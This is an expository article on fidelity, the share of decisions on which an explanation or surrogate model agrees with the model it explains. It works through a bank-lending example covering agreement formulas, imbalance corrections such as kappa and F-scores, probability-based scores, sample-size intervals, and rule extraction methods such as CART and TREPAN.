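# Fidelity: measuring an explanation by how well it predicts a model's decisions

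## What it means for an explanation to be faithful, and where fidelity comes in

Fidelity measures how well an explanation of a machine-learning model predicts the model's decisions. Organisations in health, commerce and law use models that are too complicated for anyone to follow step by step. Researchers in explainable AI develop methods that give a simpler account of what such a model did. Those accounts can be wrong. One way to check an account is to work out which decisions it implies and count how often the model makes the same ones.

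A bank trains a neural network on its past loans. The network takes an application (income, existing debt, missed payments in the last two years, length of credit history, postcode) and returns either approve or reject. This makes it a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into fixed classes. We call the network f, the target model, because its decisions are the ones that need explaining. Each past loan also has a true label, which is whether the borrower repaid, and f can get that wrong. Now f rejects an applicant who earns 42,000 a year, owes 8,400 and has missed three payments. An explanation is whatever the bank offers as an account of why f made that decision. It might highlight a few entries on the form, give a written reason, or list a few rules that roughly imitate f.

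United States law requires something like faithfulness from lenders. A lender that turns an applicant down must send a notice with the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of Regulation B requires that these "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) trace the requirement partly to an anti-discrimination purpose, because a lender who must give its real reasons will find it harder to discriminate. The regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025 and amended Regulation B in 2026, but lenders must still send accurate notices.

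### Faithful versus convincing

The lending rule requires a property that researchers call faithfulness. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning the model used. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached its forecast. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because an implausible one would at least have given the judge a reason to hesitate. The equivalent for the bank would be a rejection notice that cites missed payments when the network relies heavily on postcode.

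An explanation can easily have only one of these properties, faithfulness or plausibility. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2022), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, give the two extremes. A printout of all the network's weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to applicants. If the bank instead asked customers which factors they would consider and printed their answers as the explanation, customers would find it very plausible, but it would have nothing to do with f. An implausible explanation isn't necessarily unfaithful either. If the notice lists postcode as the main factor, the explanation method may have failed, or the network may really rely on postcode.

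Asking people to rate an explanation's faithfulness won't work, Jacovi and Goldberg point out, because anyone who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Checking whether people do better work with the explanation doesn't test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users find highlighted words more convincing than highlighted punctuation, so they trust the model at the right moments and perform better, even though the highlights are random. Jacovi and Goldberg also want to keep human-provided true labels out of the test, since a faithful method should explain f's mistakes as well as it explains f's successes.

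### From reasoning to decisions

The phrase "reflects the model's reasoning" also doesn't specify what an explanation has to get right. Shanklin and colleagues give an example from lending. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but only when they occur together. Past delinquency adds 3 points by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The notice to the applicant has room for two reasons. A common method of dividing up the score splits the joint effect evenly, 2 points to each factor, so the notice lists delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use alone would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. Whether the notice is faithful depends on whether a "principal reason" means a large share of the score or a large effect if changed,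 and the general idea of faithfulness doesn't determine which meaning is right.

Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests researchers use for faithfulness. The one that matters for fidelity, the model assumption, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. (A prediction here is what the bank would call a decision.) Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, but anyone with access to f can record its decisions, so this assumption lets researchers test whether two models reason the same way by comparing their decisions.

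They draw two corollaries from it. One is about a single explanation: an explanation is unfaithful if it results in different decisions from those of the model it explains. To see how that follows, suppose the bank offers this rule list, g, as its account of f:

- If the applicant missed two or more payments in the last two years, reject.
- Otherwise, if debt is more than 40% of income, reject.
- Otherwise, approve.

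An applicant has an income of 90,000, debts of 45,000 and no missed payments. The list gives "reject", but f approves. If f worked the way the list describes, it would have rejected the applicant too, so the list misdescribes f.

The other corollary is that an explanation method is unfaithful if it produces different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. For example, if two banks' networks make the same decision on every possible application, a method that attributes rejections to missed payments at one bank and to postcode at the other is unfaithful.

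These corollaries depend on different halves of the "if and only if". The argument against the rule list requires only that the same reasoning gives the same decisions. That is hard to deny for a network that returns the same output every time. It is less clear-cut for large language models, because, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable*, their answers to an identical input can vary between runs. The argument against the explanation method requires the converse, that the same decisions imply the same reasoning, which Lyu and colleagues reject. Treating perfect agreement as proof of faithfulness also requires the converse, so a mismatch is stronger evidence against an explanation than a match is for it.

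### Why a score and not a verdict

If the corollary about decisions is taken literally, a single applicant is enough to make the rule list unfaithful, and nearly every other explanation would fail too. A second applicant has an income of 30,000, debts of 15,000 and no missed payments. The list can't distinguish this person from the one who earns 90,000, because both have a clean payment record and both owe half their income. If f approves the richer applicant and rejects the poorer one, any list built from those two conditions will be wrong about one of them. Jacovi and Goldberg use the pigeonhole principle to make the general point that an explanation is an approximation and so loses information, which means it will differ from the model on some inputs.

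They called it unproductive to keep producing counterexamples showing that some method was not strictly faithful, and they called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They wanted a way to say that a method is faithful *enough* to be useful, and suggested that the degree of faithfulness might vary in two ways. It might vary across models and tasks, so that a method does badly on question answering but well on the sentiment of film reviews. It might also vary across inputs, so that the bank could rely on the rule list for applicants with modest incomes but not for others.

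Fidelity fits this request rather well because it measures how often the explanation gets a decision wrong, not just whether it ever does, and the bank can compute it separately for each group of applicants. Jacovi and Goldberg didn't propose it for this purpose, though. They described fidelity as a direct application of the model assumption and left the formal graded criteria as a challenge to the field.

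### The procedure

The test itself is short:

1. Take an input, such as a loan application.
2. Work out which decision the explanation implies for that input.
3. Compare the implied decision with the target model's decision.
4. Repeat over many inputs and report the share that match.

Here is the procedure on five old loans, with f as the target model and the rule list g as the explanation.

| Borrower | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Decision of f | Decision of g | Match? | Outcome of the loan |
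| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50,000 | 10,000 | 0 | approve | approve | yes | repaid |
| B | 30,000 | 15,000 | 0 | reject | reject | yes | defaulted |
| C | 36,000 | 9,000 | 2 | reject | reject | yes | repaid |
| D | 90,000 | 45,000 | 0 | approve | reject | no | repaid |
| E | 28,000 | 2,800 | 1 | approve | approve | yes | defaulted |

Four of the five decisions match, so the fidelity is 0.8. The calculation doesn't use the last column. The network and the rule list were both wrong on borrowers C and E, but these decisions still count as matches because the list is meant to describe f, not to predict repayment. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes fidelity as accuracy calculated with the model's predictions in place of the true labels.

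Fidelity also depends on which inputs are included in the average. If the table had more high earners with large debts, the score would drop, even though f and g hadn't changed. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) therefore defines fidelity as agreement under a *specified* evaluation distribution, meaning a stated population of inputs. The bank's claim that the rule list has a fidelity of 0.8 is incomplete unless the bank also says which applicants it used.

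### Explanations that run and explanations that don't

The rule list's implied decision was easy to work out because the list is itself a small model that takes an application and returns a decision. Decision trees and linear models also return decisions. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions that ends in a decision, and a linear model adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. These are all computable explanations, and one trained to imitate a target model is called a surrogate. Researchers have compared surrogates' outputs with those of their target models since at least 1995. *Unifying VXAI*, a systematic review by Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), found 34 papers that proposed some version of this comparison.

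Most explanations that ordinary people see don't return a decision when given a new application, so a person or program has to use the explanation to predict one. A bank might highlight "missed payments: 3" on a rejected application, which leaves unclear what the decision would be for an applicant with one missed payment. Or it might give the reason as "recent missed payments and a limited credit history" without specifying how recent or how limited. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed giving people the input and the explanation and asking them to predict the model's output, a test they called forward simulation. Programs can make these predictions too. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), language models read other models' written explanations and try to predict those models' behaviour.

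When a person uses an explanation to predict the model's decision, the score depends on the person as well as the explanation. Lyu and colleagues regard deriving the decision directly from the explanation as the most rigorous option for this reason. If someone reads the bank's notice and predicts f wrongly, the notice may be unfaithful, or the person may not have understood it. Plausibility can then affect a test that was supposed to exclude it. This problem is milder than when people *rate* faithfulness, because their predictions can be checked against f's actual decision.

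Some explanations that can't make predictions on their own can be converted into ones that can. SHAP and LIME are popular methods that give each input feature a number for its contribution to a decision, usually shown in a bar chart. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes a way to convert those numbers into additive models that can run on new inputs. Because the converted models only add up separate contributions, an explanation gets no credit for conveying how features interact, such as when a short credit history matters only alongside heavy credit use. A bug in the conversion can also make a sound explanation score badly. During development, the researchers found that reading the obvious field of LIME's output inverted every local model, so the converted models did worse than always guessing the mean.

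### Other measures called "fidelity"

Several well-known measures have "fidelity" in their names but test something else. For graph neural networks, which take in structures such as molecules, *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) defines fidelity+ as the drop in the model's accuracy or predicted probability after deleting the parts that an explanation marks as important, and fidelity− as the drop after keeping only those parts. A good explanation scores high on fidelity+ and low on fidelity−. Infidelity, from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019), applies to feature attributions, which are per-feature scores like those of SHAP and LIME. It is the average squared difference between the output change that the attribution predicts when the input is altered and the change that occurs. All three measure how the target model's output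 changes when parts of the input change, not whether the decision an explanation implies matches the model's own. Dembinsky and colleagues also use plain "fidelity" for what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness, and classify the comparison of decisions as "output faithfulness".

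## Computing agreement when the explanation is a decision tree or rule list

The bank's rule list appeared ready-made in the earlier example, but someone has to build it, and the usual way is to train it on the target model's own decisions. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2020), in *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, set out the procedure for models that work from film-viewing histories, supermarket purchases and other data with thousands of features. At the bank it would go like this:

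1. Run f on a large set of applications and record each decision.
2. Set aside part of the set for testing.
3. Fit a small decision tree or rule list, g, to the remaining applications, using f's decisions as the labels instead of the real outcomes of the loans.
4. Run f and g on the test applications and count how often they match.

An applicant whom the bank turned down never had the chance to repay, so has no true label. But f still gives a decision, which is all step 1 needs. The bank could even invent applicants and have f label them, as the 1996 tree-extraction algorithm TREPAN did with invented inputs.

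For step 3, Ramon and colleagues use CART, a standard algorithm that grows a tree one question at a time, each time picking the question that leaves the resulting groups least mixed. It measures mixture by Gini impurity, the chance that two random draws from a group give applicants with different decisions. Suppose f rejected 20 of 100 applicants. The impurity is 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32. Asking whether an applicant missed two or more payments separates 15 applicants, 12 of whom f rejected, from the other 85, 8 of whom f rejected. The impurities of the two groups are 0.32 and 0.17, and their average, weighted by group size, is 0.19. If no other question gives a lower average, CART puts this one at the top of the tree and repeats the search inside each group.

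Without a limit, CART can keep splitting until all the applications in each group have the same decision. That tree will be far too big to read, and it will match f on practically every training application because it has memorised them, which is why the bank needs the test applications from step 2. Ramon and colleagues stop at a depth of five questions, which allows at most 32 rules with at most five conditions each. A fidelity score is more informative when reported with the size of the surrogate. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), which extracts rules from a classifier for graphs, reports both. On one of its datasets, two methods reached perfect fidelity, one with six rules and the other with four.

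### The formula, on ten applicants

Written as a formula, the share of matches is:

F = (1/n) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

Here n is the number of test inputs and xᵢ is the i-th input. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't, so the sum counts the matches. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula for a decision tree three levels deep.

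Here g is the bank's rule list from before. Rule 1 rejects applicants with two or more missed payments, rule 2 rejects those with debt above 40% of income, and rule 3 approves everyone else.

| Applicant | Income | Debt as share of income | Missed payments | Rule that applies | g | f | 1[g = f] |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 62,000 | 20% | 0 | 3 | approve | approve | 1 |
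| 2 | 41,000 | 50% | 0 | 2 | reject | reject | 1 |
| 3 | 55,000 | 20% | 3 | 1 | reject | reject | 1 |
| 4 | 38,000 | 20% | 1 | 3 | approve | approve | 1 |
| 5 | 95,000 | 50% | 0 | 2 | reject | approve | 0 |
| 6 | 24,000 | 35% | 1 | 3 | approve | reject | 0 |
| 7 | 70,000 | 30% | 0 | 3 | approve | approve | 1 |
| 8 | 33,000 | 10% | 2 | 1 | reject | reject | 1 |
| 9 | 48,000 | 20% | 0 | 3 | approve | approve | 1 |
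| 10 | 29,000 | 10% | 0 | 3 | approve | reject | 0 |

The last column adds up to 7, so F = 7/10 = 0.7.

Rule 3 is the default rule. It has no condition, so the list returns a decision for every applicant. Without it, g would return no decision for six of these ten people, and the formula would need a convention for inputs that no rule covers.

Splitting the score by rule shows where the mismatches occur. Rule 1 matches f on both of its applicants, rule 2 on one of two, and the default on four of six. In two of the three mismatches, therefore, f rejected an applicant for some reason that the list doesn't contain. Adding a rule might fix those two, whereas the mismatch on applicant 5 suggests that rule 2 needs an exception for high earners.

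### How 96% agreement can hide half the rejections

F is easy to misread when a model makes one decision far more often than the other, as most banks' models do. Suppose f rejects 50 of 1,000 test applicants. The one-line surrogate "always approve" matches f on the other 950, so its fidelity is 95%, even though it doesn't explain why f rejected anyone.

Now take a real decision tree with these results:

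| | Tree rejects | Tree approves | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f rejects | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| f approves | 15 | 935 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The tree matches f on 25 + 935 = 960 applicants, a fidelity of 96%. That is only one percentage point better than "always approve", and the tree still misses half of the rejections, the decisions that most need explaining. *DeforestVis* (2023), a paper on a tool for inspecting surrogates, warns that plain agreement can be inadequate when the data are imbalanced or when some errors are more serious than others. The second problem applies here too, because F gives equal weight to missed rejections and wrongly predicted ones, while a regulator looking for discrimination may consider one kind of error worse than the other.

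A common correction is Cohen's kappa, which statisticians devised for measuring how far two human raters agree. *Model family selection for classification using Neural Decision Trees* (2020) uses it to compare two models, a neural network and the decision tree from which the network started. The formula is

κ = (F − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance if each model kept its own rejection rate but picked the people to reject at random. In the example f rejects 5% and the tree rejects 4%. Both would reject the same applicant with probability 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002, and both would approve with probability 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.912, so pₑ = 0.914. That gives κ = (0.96 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914) = 0.53. Perfect agreement scores 1, chance-level agreement scores 0, and anything worse than chance is negative. "Always approve" gets exactly 0, because its chance agreement is also 95%.

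Kappa can reverse a ranking based on raw agreement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares two automatic classifiers that judge whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful. On one group of cases, the classifiers agree 80.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. On another group, agreement is higher, at 82.3%, but kappa is only 0.35.

However, *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) shows that kappa isn't robust to class imbalance. Suppose the bank's tree still catches half of f's rejections and still wrongly rejects about 1.6% of the people whom f approves, but f now rejects only 50 people in 10,000. The tree then catches 25 of them and wrongly rejects about 157 others. Agreement rises to 98.2%, but kappa drops to 0.21. The tree's error rates haven't changed, so a kappa measured on one population of applicants doesn't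 carry over to another.

### Scoring each decision separately

The more direct remedy is to report agreement separately for f's rejections and approvals. The tree reproduces 25 of 50 rejections (50%) and 935 of 950 approvals (98.4%). The average of the two, balanced accuracy, is 74.2%, compared with 50% for a rule that always approves.

These percentages are recall, the share of f's decisions of one kind that the surrogate reproduces. A surrogate can get perfect recall for rejections by rejecting everyone, so precision is also needed. Precision is the share of the surrogate's decisions of one kind that match f's. The tree rejects 40 people and f rejects 25 of them, so the tree's precision for rejections is 62.5%. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is low if either of them is low. For rejections it is 0.56. (The "F" in "F-score"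 is unrelated to the F for fidelity above.) The macro-averaged F-score is the unweighted mean of the F-scores of all classes, so the 50 rejections count as much as the 950 approvals.

| Score against f's decisions | "Always approve" | Tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | 95% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.53 |
| Rejections reproduced | 0% | 50% |
| Approvals reproduced | 100% | 98.4% |
| F-score for rejections | 0 | 0.56 |
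| Macro-averaged F-score | 0.49 | 0.77 |

Several papers on rule extraction use such scores. Ramon and colleagues suggest measuring fidelity with an F-score when the target model's predictions are imbalanced. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) reports accuracy, precision, recall and F-score for its rule sets, all computed with the target model's predictions in place of true labels. *LIMEtree* (2020) gives a separate error for each of the target model's three most probable classes.

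In *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018) measured fidelity with the macro-averaged F-score. The model was a neural network that sorted newsgroup posts into four topics: space, medicine, electronics and cryptography. They trained a rule-learning algorithm, RIPPER, on the network's outputs, with a separate set of rules for each topic, and got a fidelity of 0.80. The network scored 0.82 against the true topics, so the two scores aren't comparable.

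The results for each topic are more informative than the average:

| Topic | Precision | Recall | F-score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Space | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Medicine | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Electronics | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Cryptography | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

When the rules classify a post as "cryptography", the network nearly always does too. But the rules miss 39% of the posts that the network puts in that class. A post that matches no rule gets the default class, so gaps in the rules lower recall. Sushil and colleagues noticed that single words often identify a post about space, while electronics and cryptography need combinations of several words.

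The 0.80 figure may be somewhat high, because RIPPER's results varied a lot with its settings and random seed (the standard deviation was between 10% and 18%, depending on the topic), and Sushil and colleagues kept the best-scoring rule set from many runs. They did this so that a strange rule could be attributed to the network rather than to an unlucky run of RIPPER, but the best of many scores tends to be partly due to luck unless someone tests the winning rule set again on new posts.

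The other reason is that the rules work on data that already depend on the network's decision, which probably makes that decision easier to predict. Before training RIPPER, they multiplied each word's value by a gradient and kept only the sign of the result. The gradient measures how strongly a small change in that value would affect the network's output for the class it had predicted. Applying the rules to a new post therefore requires running the network first.

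### Comparing probabilities instead of decisions

Many classifiers calculate a probability before they decide. Suppose the bank's network estimates each applicant's probability of default and rejects anyone at 0.5 or above. As Burger points out, 0.51 and 0.99 then become the same decision. If the surrogate also returns probabilities, the bank can compare those directly. Write f(x) and g(x) for the two probabilities of default, and take four new applicants:

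| Applicant | f(x) | g(x) | Same decision? | Squared difference | Squared Hellinger distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K | 0.51 | 0.49 | no | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |
| L | 0.99 | 0.60 | yes | 0.1521 | 0.1660 |
| M | 0.10 | 0.20 | yes | 0.0100 | 0.0101 |
| N | 0.40 | 0.30 | yes | 0.0100 | 0.0055 |

The models agree on 75% of decisions. The only mismatch is K, where they differ very slightly. They differ most on L, which counts as a match. The mean squared difference, D(g,f), is 0.043, and nearly all of it is due to L.

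Squared Hellinger distance is an alternative that compares the square roots of the probabilities. With two outcomes it equals 1 − √(f(x)g(x)) − √((1 − f(x))(1 − g(x))). M and N have the same squared difference, but the squared Hellinger distance is nearly twice as large for M, because moving from 10% to 20% doubles a small risk. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) use it for classification in *EXPLAINREDUCE*. They prefer it on numerical grounds to the better-known Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which becomes infinite if the surrogate gives zero probability to an outcome to which the target model gives a positive probability.

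Burger justifies squaring the difference with an argument from forecasting. The Brier score of a forecast p is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose f gives an applicant a default probability of 0.8, g gives 0.6, and the true probability is 0.8. The expected Brier score of f is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, and that of g is 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.20. The difference, 0.04, equals (0.8 − 0.6)². This works for any pair of probabilities, because the expected score of g is (g(x) − f(x))² + f(x)(1 − f(x)), and the last term is the expected score of f. The squared disagreement is therefore the surrogate's regret, meaning how much worse its forecasts would do than f's if f were right. The argument doesn't require f to be right, but it does require g's output to be a probability of the same event. A linear surrogate that returns −0.1 for some applicant fails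 that condition.

### Measuring against a reference predictor

A mean squared difference of 0.043 is hard to judge by itself. It would be poor if f gave every applicant nearly the same probability, since a constant guess could do better. Burger's Target-Model Skill builds that comparison into the score:

TMS = 1 − D(g,f) / D(r,f)

where r is a reference predictor that someone has to choose and state. A score of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces f exactly, 0 means that it does no better than r, and a negative score means that it does worse. (The formula needs a reference that disagrees with f at least somewhere, or it divides by zero.)

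Suppose r always predicts 0.5, the average of f over the four applicants. Then D(r,f) is 0.103 and the skill is 0.58. If r always predicts 0.2 instead, perhaps because that was the average among last year's applicants, D(r,f) rises to 0.193, and the same surrogate's skill rises to 0.78 because the reference is worse.

R-squared, the measure used in regression, is the special case where r is the average of f over the test inputs. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) uses R-squared as its fidelity score, averaged over many local surrogates that each imitate the target model around one input.

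The formula also works on plain decisions if we code "reject" as 1 and "approve" as 0, because every mismatch then has a squared difference of 1. D(g,f) is 0.04 for the tree with 96% agreement and 0.05 for "always approve". The tree's skill relative to "always approve" is 1 − 0.04/0.05 = 0.2, which seems a fairer summary than 96%.

Target-Model Skill is also much lower than the kappa of 0.53 because the two scores use different references. Kappa equals 1 − (1 − F)/(1 − pₑ), which has the same form as Target-Model Skill, but its reference is a predictor that rejects 4% of applicants at random. That predictor disagrees with f 8.6% of the time, so it is easier to beat than "always approve".

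### Scores that share a name but not a scale

Papers call many of these quantities "fidelity", including some that measure error. Seppäläinen and colleagues define fidelity as an average loss and note that "somewhat paradoxically, lower fidelity is better". Burger avoids the confusion by calling the mean squared difference a "fidelity loss".

*Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees* (Lahiri and Edakunni, 2020) uses a fidelity measure for classification where higher is better and one for regression where lower is better. The first is the share of matching labels. The second is the root of the mean squared difference divided by the standard deviation of f's predictions. In the same table, a linear surrogate scores 0.89 on a heart-disease classification task and 0.83 on a forest-fire regression task. Although the two scores are similar, the regression score corresponds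 to an R-squared of only about 0.31.

*BELLATREX* (Dedja, Nakano and colleagues, 2022) uses another definition of fidelity, 1 minus the distance between the model's prediction and the explanation's. For regression, Munoz and colleagues divide each difference between the two predictions by the larger one, average the results and subtract that average from 1. A difference of 0.1 therefore lowers the score five times as much when the larger prediction is 0.2 as when it is 1.

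Here is what the main definitions give for applicants K to N, with the regression scores treating the probability as the quantity to predict:

| Definition of fidelity | Score | Better when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of matching decisions | 0.75 | higher |
| 1 minus average distance | 0.85 | higher |
| 1 minus average relative difference | 0.70 | higher |
| R-squared | 0.58 | higher |
| Root mean squared difference, standardised | 0.65 | lower |
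| Mean squared Hellinger distance | 0.045 | lower |

These are all correct descriptions of one surrogate on one set of inputs. A reader who finds 0.85 in one paper and 0.58 in another can't tell from those scores which surrogate is better. The same goes for comparisons within a paper. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) scores its own surrogate by matching labels and a version of LIME by R-squared. The LIME surrogate explained 21.7% of the variance in the target's probabilities, which is poor, but it might still have matched most of the target's decisions.

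### How many inputs the test needs

Even with one agreed definition, a score from a limited number of inputs is an estimate. If a surrogate matches f on 95 of 100 applicants, the Wilson method, which is standard for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 89% to 98% for the match rate over the whole population. With 950 matches in 1,000, the interval narrows to about 93.5% to 96%.

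The simpler textbook formula, F ± 1.96 × √(F(1 − F)/n), is unreliable near 100%. If all 100 decisions match, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the surrogate is certain to match the model every time. A better approach is to find the largest mismatch rate e that would still give a perfect result at least 5% of the time. The chance of n matches in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. So 100 matches out of 100 are still compatible with a mismatch rate of about 3%. With 1,000 out of 1,000, the limit falls to about 0.3%, or 600 people a year at a bank with 200,000 annual applicants.

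Scores for a rare decision are much less certain because they are based on fewer cases. The tree in the earlier example reproduced 25 of f's 50 rejections. The 95% interval for that share is about 37% to 63%, even though the test had 1,000 applicants.

The tree's lead over "always approve" is also uncertain. The two predictors differ only on the 40 people the tree rejects. The tree matches f on 25 of them and "always approve" matches f on the other 15. Forty tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time, so we can't rule out that the two predictors match f equally often. The tree is still more useful because it finds some of the rejections, but plain agreement doesn't show this well.

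All of these calculations assume that the test inputs are a random sample from the population of interest and that the surrogate is fixed. They don't include the variation from retraining the surrogate, which was large for Sushil and colleagues.

### A surrogate that imitates a language model

Surrogates can take forms other than trees and rule lists. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a surrogate for a language model, called a replacement model, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic built to follow the model's computation step by step. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) by passing the text through a series of layers. Within these layers, attention components move information between positions in the text, and components called MLPs transform the information at each position. The units of an MLP are often hard to interpret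 because each responds to many unrelated things.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It is trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using "features", many of which correspond to concepts people can recognise, and a penalty during training keeps the number of active features small. The largest version for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active at each token on average. The replacement model uses the transcoder's output in place of every MLP and leaves attention unchanged. Like a decision tree, it can run on new inputs.

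The replacement model was tested by giving it and the original model the same text and checking whether their most probable next tokens matched. This is the agreement formula with tokens as the decisions. The largest replacement model matched the original on 50% of prompts.

Agreement of 50% would be terrible for the bank's tree, but it is harder to reach with a language model, which chooses among many thousands of tokens, whereas the bank's network has two possible decisions. A trivial predictor such as "always the most common token" would rarely match the language model's choice. The prompts were also relatively hard, because Ameisen and colleagues used only cases where the original model's confidence was below 80%, to filter out "boring" tokens. Easy tokens would presumably have raised the score. They also kept only cases where the original model predicted the next token correctly, so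 the 50% doesn't measure how well the replacement reproduces the model's mistakes.

The transcoder scored much better on internal quantities, with a normalised error of about 11.5% in reproducing the MLPs' outputs. But small errors in one layer feed into the next and can together change the output token.

For any single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues can force a perfect match with the original model by copying its attention patterns and correcting the transcoder's errors at each layer. They use this corrected version to study individual prompts. Its 100% agreement is not evidence in its favour, because the corrections guarantee it, and they say the two models may still use different mechanisms.

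*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November 2026, still puts the figure for the uncorrected model at about 50%. Other ways of building a replacement may do better. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active of the MLPs' own units (around 50 works well) and trained a simple linear correction for each layer. Across the models they tested, these replacements had a lower KL divergence from the original's output probabilities than replacements built from transcoders that work one layer at a time, though they were worse at reproducing the MLPs' outputs. Part of the advantage in KL divergence may arise because the linear corrections were trained partly to reduce it.

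## Why high fidelity and high accuracy can conflict

A bank may extract a decision tree from its network to learn how the network decides, which requires high fidelity, or to get a readable model that predicts repayment well enough to replace the network, which requires high accuracy. Researchers have often tried to raise both scores at once. This works up to a point, after which raising one lowers the other.

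### Fidelity in early rule extraction

Fidelity comes from research on rule extraction, which turns a trained neural network into if-then rules. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces the field to the late 1980s, when Gallant devised a routine to extract rules from a simple network.

Many early methods worked on the network's internal weights. Each unit in a network adds up weighted inputs and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold, so a method could search for every combination of inputs that is enough to switch a unit on and write each one as a rule. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, ran a limited version of this search on networks that classify DNA sequences and still got over 300 rules per network. Their own method, MofN, produced far fewer rules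 by grouping inputs with similar weights. They compared the two methods on both accuracy and fidelity.

In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) proposed four criteria that became the field's standard for judging extracted rules: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Rules are consistent if those extracted in different training sessions give the same decisions. Researchers usually measure comprehensibility by counting the rules and the conditions in each.

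*Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1994) replaced the search for rules with a learning problem, using the network itself to label inputs. The bank's procedure for building a surrogate comes from this idea.

### How TREPAN grows a tree

TREPAN is the best-known algorithm of this kind. Craven and Shavlik designed it in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996) to address a weakness of ordinary tree algorithms such as CART, which run short of data as the tree grows. If only 12 of the bank's past applicants reach some node, CART has to choose the next question from those 12. TREPAN generates more applicants who meet the conditions that lead to the node, drawing a random value for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data. It then labels them by running the network on them. In the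 experiments, it used at least 1,000 inputs, including both real and generated ones, to choose each question.

TREPAN also chooses where to grow the tree next. For each node n that it could expand, it calculates

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity(n) is the estimated agreement between tree and network on those inputs. Suppose 40% of the bank's applicants reach one node, where the tree matches the network 95% of the time, and 10% reach another, where it matches 70% of the time. The scores are 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02 and 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, so TREPAN expands the smaller node. Each score is the share of all applicants who arrive at that node and get the wrong prediction of f's decision. Added up over all the end points of the tree, the scores equal 1 − F.

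TREPAN uses m-of-n tests, which can be more complicated than CART's. An input passes if it meets at least m of n listed conditions. The bank's tree might test whether an applicant meets at least two of these three: a missed payment in the last year, debt above 40% of income, and a credit history shorter than two years. A tree that tests one condition at a time needs several tests to express the same thing. To build an m-of-n test, TREPAN starts with the best single condition and adds others one by one, each time either keeping m the same or raising it by one.

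TREPAN stops growing a branch once it estimates with 95% confidence that the network makes the same decision for at least 95% of the inputs there. It limits the whole tree to 15 internal nodes (questions) to keep it readable.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four two-class problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (short DNA sequences that start a gene's expression), recognising protein-coding DNA, and predicting the party of US House members from their votes. For comparison, they ran C4.5, a standard tree algorithm, on the true labels.

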